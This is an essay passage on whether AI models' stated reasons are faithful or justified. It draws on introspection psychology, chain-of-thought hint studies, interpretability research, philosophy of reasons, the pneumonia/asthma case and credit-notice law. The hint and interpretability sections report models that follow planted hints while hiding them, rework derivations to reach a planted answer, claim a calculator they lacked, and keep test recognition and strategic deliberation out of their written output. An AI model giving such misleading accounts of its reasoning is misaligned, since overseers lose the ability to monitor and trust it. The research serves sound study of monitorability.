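METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written about what they were doing and why, but SmartCredit leaves no such evidence. Language models state reasons when asked, and many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Suppose that Herbert, the personnel manager, pastes April's and Tom's applications into a chatbot and asks whom he should hire. The chatbot recommends Tom and writes that he has more relevant experience. Herbert can ask three things about this:

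- Is Tom's experience a good reason to hire him?
- Did it produce the recommendation?
- Did the chatbot recommend Tom for that reason?

Herbert can judge whether the chatbot's stated reason is a good one from the applications alone. The reason is faithful if it names what actually produced the recommendation. A good reason can be unfaithful. For example, the chatbot might favour whichever application comes last, in which case it would have recommended April if Herbert had pasted the applications in the other order. A faithful statement also need not give a motivating reason. For example, a till receipt lists the prices that made up the total, although the till has no motives.

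### People who name the wrong cause

People also cite reasons that did not influence them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers, pretending to run a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

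In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples from various categories. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon", for instance, made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

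Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

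According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain their own responses don't observe what produced them. They rely on general theories about what usually causes such responses, so they tend to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Their best evidence comes from a study in which students read an upsetting scene from a novel, some with and some without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported. If the readers had been consulting their own experience, we would expect their answers to differ from those of people who were guessing.

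These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. What people were mistaken about is also debatable. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might have judged that the pair on the right had a finer knit and chosen it for that reason. The position of the stockings would then explain why she made that judgment, and so be part of what Malle calls the causal history of her reason. Her answer would leave out the effect of position but correctly give her motivating reason.

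This defence works only if she made the judgment before she chose. It is less convincing for the student who names Tide and only thinks of his mother's laundry when someone asks him why. With Herbert's chatbot, one would also have to find out whether Tom's experience played any part before the chatbot wrote the sentence about it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test language models in much the same way. They plant a hint that changes a model's answer, then count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert could sway models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that in their tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet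 acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. (*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead describes 25 per cent as a low that occurred with some kinds of hint.)

Young tested twelve models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One kind of hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the comparison. The other five produced 10,276 influenced answers:

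| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| This was the answer key, in data attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

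The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the counting method. When Young used a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate for the same answers rose to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit than theirs, which might explain part of the difference. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report noticeable causes more accurately, though Young did not test this. A single unhinted run is also a weak baseline, since a model that is unsure of its answer may change it for reasons other than the hint.

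Where one looks for the stated reason matters even more. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the written reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks this gap suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. But a final answer may be meant only to show that the chosen option is correct, which doesn't require describing how the model came to choose it. Either way, someone like Herbert who reads only the final answer would seldom learn about the hint.

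### Reasoning that does the work

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe compared hints that a model can copy with hints that it has to work out. They tested eleven models, each on 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in data attached to the question, while a complex hint encoded a wrong answer in a puzzle such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Here X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

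All eleven models chose a wrong option more often when a simple hint pointed to it, and in many of these cases they did not acknowledge the hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it and subtracting the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but only 3 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always worked through them openly.

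One explanation is that a model has to write out its reasoning when it can't solve the puzzle otherwise, much as a person does long division on paper to get the answer. With a simple hint, the model may already have an answer, and the reasoning need only make it look right. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it explicitly. They also found that models often wrote out their working for puzzles they could have solved without it, so necessity can't be the only cause.

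They also tested OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. After training on example answers, it did not acknowledge the hint in about 43 per cent of the cases in which it followed one. It often derived the correct answer, noted that the planted one was different and gave the planted one anyway, in one case adding "I'm not sure why". After further training on which of two answers people prefer, the figure was 57 per cent. At this stage the model was more likely to rework its derivation until it arrived at the planted answer, and to present the result as its own insight. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that how often a model acknowledges its reasons depends partly on how its developers trained it.

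### What a missing mention shows

A model that doesn't mention a hint may have given an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out that no short text could describe everything in a network that affected an answer. They ran hint tests on three fairly small models and found that at least 80 per cent of the explanations counted as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. The reasoning had therefore helped produce those answers, although it never mentioned the hint.

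Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. One way to do this is to give a model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If the model still chooses the hinted answer, the reasoning must have carried the hint's influence. They found that reasoning can carry part of this influence even when it doesn't mention the hint.

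This resembles the case of the shopper who thinks the stockings on the right have a finer knit. A hint might lead a model to write a bad chemistry argument, which might then lead it to the hinted answer. The argument would faithfully explain the last step, but not why the model found the argument convincing. Herbert would want to know both. If the order of the applications made the chatbot exaggerate Tom's experience, an explanation that mentioned only the experience would mislead Herbert, even if the recommendation did depend on it.

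Another of Zaman and Srivastava's results is less persuasive. They had the models answer each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. For one model, with the hint about a professor, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent for 16 attempts. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness. But if each explanation had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. Someone who read a single explanation would still find no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time. More attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint.

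### Adding 36 and 59

Hint studies examine a model from outside, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum's approximate size while another, running in parallel, computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

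Carrying the one is a correct method, so the model gave a good justification for its answer, but it had used a different method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models. Those models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and appear to add them by a process like turning the hands of a clock.

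The model's explanation of carrying probably comes from the many texts in which people explain addition. Learning to explain addition is separate from learning to add, and neither task requires the explanation to match the method the model uses. Nisbett and Wilson might say that the model is giving the standard theory of how people add. But if the model wrote out the columns and carried the 1 before answering, it could use those steps to get the answer, and the same explanation could then accurately describe what it did.

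Anthropic researchers found both faithful and unfaithful explanations in the same model. When it took the square root of 0.64, the steps it stated matched its internal computation. It couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, but in one case it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. When the user suggested an answer to such a problem, the model chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. One unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't show that a model's other explanations are unfaithful.

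### Whether a model can report on itself

Some critics think a model could not explain itself even in principle. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the explanation comes from another run of the model. To reflect how the answer came about, this run would need access to facts such as which parameters or internal activity produced the answer. Without such access, the explanation is only more text of the same kind as the answer. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

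Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. The lawyers were asking about the cases rather than ChatGPT's reasons, but they made a similar mistake by treating more output from the same source as independent evidence. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful, for example by giving a user arguments for and against an answer. He suggests that chatbots should add a warning that exoplanations do not explain how the chatbot produced its answer.

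An explanation can be faithful even if it comes from a new run. When someone explains why she left a meeting, her explanation also comes from a new process in her brain, and its faithfulness depends on whether that process draws on what made her leave. In a typical language model, each new token depends on the internal states that the model computed for the earlier text, as well as on the words themselves. The information Sarkar asks for could therefore be partly available, but whether a model uses it is an empirical question.

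In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published evidence about this. They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Let *h* be the list of numbers that a model holds at some middle layer, and *h*′ the list at its final layer, at the same point in the text or later. They calculated

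*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

which measures how a tiny change in *h* would alter *h*′. They took the average over a thousand sample texts, so that *J* would capture what a state generally disposes the model to say, not just its effect in one context. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then converting the result into scores for every possible token gives a list of the words that the state makes more likely. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted. But the list at the middle layers included words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", which were not in its answer.

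At any moment, only a small number of these states are strongly active, and the model also uses them for other tasks. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a state for "France", which the model can use to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked such states, the model still conversed normally but lost much of its ability to reason. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the states the training had added.

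This weakens Sarkar's claim that a model's explanations can't reflect how it produced an answer, because some of the states that a model can report also affect what it does. But it doesn't show that a model reports the right states when asked why it gave an answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a model's processing lies outside these states. If that includes the two processes that add 36 and 59, the model couldn't describe them and would have to rely on what people usually say about addition. The method is also approximate, and its basic form detects only concepts that a single token can express.

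An agent's messages give an investigator good evidence about some of its reasoning, but not a complete record. Gurnee and colleagues also report that a model's strategic deliberations and its recognition that it was in a test sometimes appeared in its internal states but not in its output. So the model's developer, Anthropic, has found that what a model writes can leave out considerations that influence it.

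### Being held to what one has said

All of these experiments treat a stated reason as a report that is either accurate or not. The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that giving a reason is more like making a promise. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because he owes too much commits herself to the claim that he does, and to treating such debts as a reason against lending. Other people can ask what entitles her to say this. If the applicant proves that he has repaid the debts, she loses her entitlement and has to withdraw the reason, and perhaps the refusal.

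On this view, her answer binds her even if it was unfaithful. If she really refused him out of revenge, he can still hold her to what she said about his debts and ask why she approved a neighbour who owed more. Faithfulness is therefore not necessary for giving a reason in Brandom's sense, and the till receipt example shows that it isn't enough either.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to Claude Sonnet's short answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments and tested them by pushing the discussion towards more morally loaded terms, then asking the model to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but Muhammad concluded that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". Someone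 who owns a withdrawal makes clear which earlier claims they are giving up and what else they can no longer say.

One conversation with one model is weak evidence, and people often fail this test too. A politician who changes his mind may say his new position is what he always meant. But his critics can quote his old speech, and he is open to criticism whether or not he admits the change. It is less clear who is open to criticism when a chatbot does the same.

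Holding the chatbot to its stated reasons is a bigger problem than its forgetting them. If the loan officer forgets what she told the applicant, she is still committed to it, and he can remind her. Herbert can remind the chatbot too, as long as the conversation lasts. But suppose it tells Herbert that experience matters most and, in another conversation, tells April's sister that a good degree does. If the speaker is the trained model, it has committed itself to both claims, and discovering the conflict need not change anything in it. If each conversation has its own speaker, there is no conflict, but by next week Herbert may have nobody to hold to the recommendation. He could paste in the old text, but the new speaker might abandon it as easily as defend it.

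A system that stored its commitments and checked new statements against them would do better. It could refuse to tell April's sister something that contradicted what it had told Herbert, or correct the earlier recommendation. This might still not satisfy Brandom, because commitments in his sense also depend on how speakers treat one another. But developers could reduce at least part of the fault Muhammad found, and it doesn't show that no machine could ever give a reason. Muhammad himself concludes only that the explanations current models give are tools for people who exchange reasons, and that the models do not yet clearly take part in that exchange.

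### When a faithful reason is enough

Suppose Herbert's chatbot passes every test of faithfulness. It still recommends Tom when Herbert reverses the order of the applications, and it recommends April when he swaps their years of experience. Researchers also find that an internal state representing Tom's experience produced both the recommendation and the sentence explaining it. Whether the chatbot recommended Tom *for* that reason still depends on which account of acting for a reason is right.

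On Baum and colleagues' functional picture, Tom's experience was the chatbot's reason for its recommendation, because it played the right role in producing the output. Dennett would also require that treating the chatbot as wanting Herbert to hire the best candidate be useful for predicting its recommendations. On Davidson's account, this want, or something like it, would have to be among the causes of the recommendation. Faithfulness doesn't establish that, because the sentence about Tom's experience can accurately describe what produced the output even if the chatbot wants nothing.

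Boghossian's taking condition is more interesting here than it was for SmartCredit. Suppose the chatbot writes "experience matters most for this job" before it answers, and recommends April instead if Herbert changes this sentence to "a good degree matters most". The recommendation then depends on a sentence in the chatbot's reasoning that presents experience as counting in a candidate's favour. SmartCredit's calculations contained nothing like this. A sceptic can reply that the sentence has this meaning only for Herbert, and the dispute is then again about whether the model has beliefs.

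Anscombe requires knowledge without observation, so on her account it matters how the chatbot arrived at its statement. If the chatbot mentioned experience only because recruiters usually do, its statement would be true by luck. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, similarly, sometimes explain their own behavior correctly only because their general theories happen to fit. A stated reason that came from the same internal state as the recommendation would be closer to the knowledge Anscombe requires, although it might still be only an accurate report.

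An unfaithful stated reason doesn't show that a model acted for no reason. On Glock's view, a dog acts for a reason when it brings its lead, even though it gives no explanation. The loan officer who refused her neighbour out of revenge, but claimed it was because of his debts, also had a reason. To show that the chatbot had no reason to recommend Tom, a critic would need evidence about what it wants or believes.

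## Justifying an output without giving the model motives

If the no-reasons argument succeeds, neither SmartCredit nor any other trained model has motivating reasons. Facts can still count for or against what a model does, and Babic and colleagues use this to propose justification as an alternative to explanation. They argue that an effective explanation must supply the motivating reason for a decision, and that methods such as LIME are meant to do this but fail. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give regardless of what happened inside the model. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

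Two of them, Babic and Cohen, had earlier criticised a similar idea in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had argued that a bank with an opaque model may give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits her file, such as a low income, whether or not it led to the refusal. Babic and Cohen compare this to a dater who turns you down, saying they never date anyone under six feet tall. You later see the dater with someone much shorter. The dater replies that the explanation was sincere because height is a permissible reason for rejecting people, but you wanted to know the dater's own reason.

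The objection is to passing off a justification as an explanation, so a bank can avoid it by being open about which it is offering. Babic and Cohen suggest how with another example, in which a judge refuses a prisoner parole and the prisoner asks her clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells him he was refused because he lacked one. It would be more honest to say that nobody knows why the judge refused him, but that her decision is defensible on several grounds and a diploma might have helped. The clerk could just as easily have noticed that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. A method that only looks for patterns can't distinguish these two explanations, because doing so requires knowing what parole is for.

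### What makes a model justifiable

Babic and colleagues call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable enough ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. The justification may appeal to the outcomes, the process that led to them, or both. They imagine a model that orders 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It gives the first fifty places to White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and the rest to Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. This outcome is hard to justify. But if coin flips had settled the order, one could argue that the result was acceptable because the process was neutral.

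That defence isn't credible in practice. A random order would put all the White patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. The queue is therefore overwhelming evidence that the process wasn't random, and even someone who cares only about the process has to consider the outcomes.

In another of their examples, a health service decides to treat the sickest patients in a flu outbreak and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as White ones. If the White patients really are sicker, the policy may still be justified. If the service's tests more often miss serious illness in Black patients, the service is failing at its own aim of treating the sickest. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so the service has to find out how its tests work to tell them apart.

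Babic and colleagues argue that trust doesn't require this kind of understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple program for allocating organs. Although it weighs all the right factors, anyone who read it would trust it less because it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

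The sports car example shows that transparency can reduce trust, but also that it can be useful, since patients might have gone on trusting an opaque program when they shouldn't. The comparison with paracetamol is also limited, because researchers tested the drug in clinical trials, where they could compare people who took it with people who didn't. But developers often train models on records of what hospitals or banks happened to do, and these can be a poor guide to what would happen if people acted on a model's outputs.

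### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Given a patient who died and a patient who survived from one set of records, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86 per cent of cases. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did so in 77 per cent.

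Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. As in Zerilli's example, the pattern was real but resulted from treatment, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

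The records therefore showed how often asthmatics die *when hospitals treat them as high-risk*. To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know how often they would die if it sent them home. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of asthmatics receive intensive care and 5 per cent of these die, while 20 per cent of those without it die. The death rate in the records is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 20, or 5.75 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for all patients in one of the project's datasets. A model trained on such records would rate asthmatics as safer than average, and a hospital that relied on it would tend to send them home, where one in five would die.

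Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatics in those records would have received intensive care as well. Caruana points out that collecting the right data would be unethical, since hospitals would have to withhold care from people who need it. The patients' asthma explained their low predicted risk, even though it was a reason to admit them.

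The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the mistake about asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive.

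Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible model that people can still read. If *p* is a patient's chance of dying, the model calculates

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant baseline, each *f*ⱼ gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair of features. A doctor can view each contribution as a graph and correct it if it is wrong. The model again rated asthmatics as safer. It also gave lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The earlier project had not noticed these two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The model was slightly more accurate than two less readable methods.

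Babic and colleagues' account doesn't recommend trusting the neural networks, because they were never reliable for deciding whom to send home. But the researchers discovered this problem by reading another model's rules. They had to know how asthma affected the predictions, but didn't have to attribute motives to the networks. Babic and colleagues' claim that a model can be trusted without an explanation is most plausible where people can test the results of acting on its outputs, as they can test the effects of taking paracetamol.

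### A right output on an irrelevant basis

Suppose a model rates a young woman with mild pneumonia as low-risk because she has asthma, and she would in fact recover at home. Her age, normal breathing and normal temperature all favour sending her home, so a doctor who knows these facts can justify doing so. Babic and colleagues compare this way of assessing an output to an appeal. An appeal judge considers whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not what actually led the trial judge to her decision.

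A doctor who knows only the model's rating, however, has no good reason to send this patient home, because an asthmatic who would die at home might get the same rating. The facts that justify the output don't justify relying on the model. A justified output may be enough for a hospital reviewing one past decision, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model in the future needs to know whether it can rely on the model.

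What led to a decision can matter even in a single case. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, however sound her opinion was. Similarly, if a bank refuses someone a loan because of her race, she has a complaint even if her debts would have justified the refusal. A model can't take bribes, but the applicant's race might still have affected its output. To rule this out, the bank has to find out what affected her score, which it can't learn from a list of good reasons for refusing her.

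Babic and colleagues also think that ordinary requests for explanation are mostly requests for justification. If a child throws a rock at a window, his parents ask why he thought it was acceptable, not how he bent down and moved his arm. But their question is about what the child thought, and he could answer it with "I wanted to see if it would break," which doesn't justify anything. The example shows that people seldom want a mechanical description, but they could still want a motive.

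### Designers, institutions and the single case

If SmartCredit has no reasons of its own, one can look for them in the people who built it and the bank that uses it. Kolarova and Schmude argue that every automated decision system contains human choices. They use three categories from Barocas and colleagues. Some programs apply rules that an office already had, such as rules about who is eligible for welfare. Some models learn from past human decisions, as in automated grading and in SmartCredit, which learned from human assessors. Others find their own rules for predicting a target that someone chose, as in predictive policing.

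When a program applies rules that people wrote, their reasons for those rules can apply to each case. Suppose an office refuses housing benefit to anyone with savings above a certain limit, because the money is for people who can't pay their rent. A claimant can learn that her savings were over the limit and why the people who wrote the rule chose to count that against her.

Nobody chose what role Lucie's late payments would play in SmartCredit. Its designers had a reason to train it to match the assessors' scores, which seemed a good guide to who would repay. The bank may have adopted SmartCredit because it was quicker than its staff and made fewer mistakes. But a reason for Lucie's score would be a fact about *her* that favours 550 over 800.

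The designers' and the bank's reasons, like the history of SmartCredit's training, are the same for every applicant, so they can't add up to such a fact. Suppose SmartCredit judges 95 applicants in 100 correctly. That may be an excellent reason to adopt it, but the reason applies equally to the five it misjudges, so it can't show whether Lucie is one of them. Likewise, a hospital in the 1990s could have had good reasons to choose the most accurate model, but those reasons would not have made its asthmatic patients low-risk.

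The bank can reply that it does have a reason in Lucie's case, because it has grounds for trusting SmartCredit's scores and hers was 550. That may well be the bank's motivating reason for *refusing the loan*, and perhaps a good one, but it isn't a reason for the *score*.

A more ambitious reply uses John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) applies to AI. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure. If SmartCredit's scores could be justified in the same way, the reasons for adopting it would apply to Lucie's case after all. But a trial includes evidence about the particular defendant, which she can dispute. If a court convicted people on the basis of a score, without saying what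 they had done, its verdicts could not be justified in the way that verdicts in ordinary trials are.

The reasons of designers and institutions are still worth knowing. Kolarova and Schmude distinguish local justifications, which concern a person's own outcome, from global ones, which concern the system. They argue that a justification should give several points of view and invite disagreement. In one example, they drafted two sheets for jobseekers about a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate their chances of finding work. One sheet gave arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm jobseekers, and the other listed the agency's ethical principles.

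Both sheets concern the system as a whole. They might help a jobseeker decide whether the agency should rate people at all, but they wouldn't tell her why *she* got a low rating. Kolarova and Schmude warn that a justification without an explanation can satisfy its reader even if the system discriminates. Global justifications may still make an unwelcome outcome easier to accept. Kolarova and Schmude cite Lee and colleagues, who let the people affected by a food donation system choose how much weight it gave to factors such as income and travel time. Having that choice made people more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere.

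### Keeping to a stated reason

A stated reason is also worth more if whoever gives it keeps to it. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters objects to Zerilli's comparison of human and machine opacity on the grounds that people tend to keep to the reasons they give, while an explanation from LIME has no effect on a model's later outputs. A loan officer may be wrong when she says that she refused an applicant because of his debts. But having said it, she may check other applicants' debts more carefully to avoid looking inconsistent, so her stated reason can become a good guide to her later decisions.

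Peters worries that explaining a model's outputs as reasons misleads people into expecting the consistency they can often expect from a person. Babic and Cohen describe how this could go wrong at a law school that uses a neural network to select students. The network rejects two applicants with very different profiles, and a method like LIME fits a separate straight line to the network's behaviour near each of them. Each line explains why the school rejected one applicant but implies that it should have admitted the other. If the two applicants compare their explanations, they will discover that the school applied neither rule.

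Peters describes what people tend to do, and some people ignore the reasons they have given. An institution can also do some of the regulating for a model. When the pneumonia researchers changed the weight for asthma, they made the model's later predictions conform to a reason they accepted, that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Similarly, the bank could promise Lucie that late payments from her early twenties will not count against her, then test SmartCredit and retrain or overrule it if they do. Kolarova and Schmude think the people affected should be able to trigger a review, for example when an organisation claims that its system ignores race but a decision looks biased. But they think governing institutions should have the main responsibility for checking.

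### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Some philosophers think explaining a model's outputs is unnecessary if the model is accurate enough. Alex London argues that medicine has often not understood in theory why effective treatments work, and that patients would suffer if doctors chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

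Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. He cites Schemmer and colleagues, who asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by a model that was 86 per cent accurate were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. People can also rely on a model too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with a model's help. Those whose model was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose model was 75 per cent accurate.

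It is less clear that explanations would solve these problems. Buijsman acknowledges that lists of important features and counterfactual explanations have made little or no difference in experiments. He suggests this is because they don't help people understand the model, and points to a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task did reduce over-reliance. His interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still thin.

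His argument about challenging decisions is stronger. A bank could publish SmartCredit's purpose, error rates and known biases without explaining any single score, and people could use these to object to the system as a whole. But a generally acceptable system can still make a mistake about Lucie, and she can't argue with the reasoning behind her refusal without knowing it. Babic and colleagues' normative reasons would help her only if they included facts about her own case that she could dispute.

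Buijsman proposes explaining the decision rather than the model. He describes a system for detecting sepsis that suggests which tests to run but doesn't provide a diagnosis. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the system. He also discusses a health insurer that automatically pays claims that a model scores highly. Employees assess the rest without the model's help, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

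The bank could use SmartCredit in the same way, approving high scorers and sending Lucie's file to a loan officer who doesn't see her score. If the officer refused her, Lucie could ask for reasons in the ordinary sense, and the officer would have some to give. The officer would still know that SmartCredit had not approved the application, which might prejudice her against it, and the bank would have to pay for her time.

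This arrangement also requires that approving one person doesn't mean refusing another. An insurer can pay every valid claim, but a hospital can't move one patient up the queue for a kidney without moving someone else down. If a model automatically put some patients at the top, those below them would wait longer because of its outputs, even if a doctor ordered the rest of the queue.

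## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

The bank in Lucie's story chose to explain its decision, but in the United States or the European Union the law would require it to tell her something. Lawmakers don't say whether "reasons" and "explanation" mean what motivated a decision, what explains it or what justifies it, so we have to look at what a lender must disclose to find out which they mean.

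### The American credit notice

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. Telling her that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't enough. Even if the bank's own reason for refusing Lucie was her score of 550, the bank would have to disclose the main factors that produced that score.

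The official commentary on the regulation treats human and automated decisions separately. If an employee judges the application, the lender's reasons must relate to the factors the employee actually reviewed, and if the lender uses a scoring system, to the factors the system actually scored. The lender has to name a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

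For a scoring system, then, the law demands explanatory reasons. It doesn't allow the bank to pick any legitimate reason that fits the file, as Hadfield had proposed. Lucie's notice might read:

> We have refused your mortgage application. The principal reasons are your credit card payment record and the accounts you follow on Twitter.

Nothing in this notice implies that SmartCredit had a motive, or that the accounts she follows are a good reason to refuse her.

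It is harder to determine which factors are the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose that a simple system gave points for three factors:

| Factor | Lucie's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
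|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 80 |
| Accounts followed | 20 | 75 | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| Income | 60 | 110 | 50 | 170 | 110 |

If the bank names two factors, a notice based on the first method lists her payment record and the accounts she follows on Twitter. A notice based on the second lists her income and her payment record, so she never learns that the bank used her Twitter data. Both notices would be accurate, because one explains why she did worse than people who barely got a loan, and the other explains why she did worse than the average applicant.

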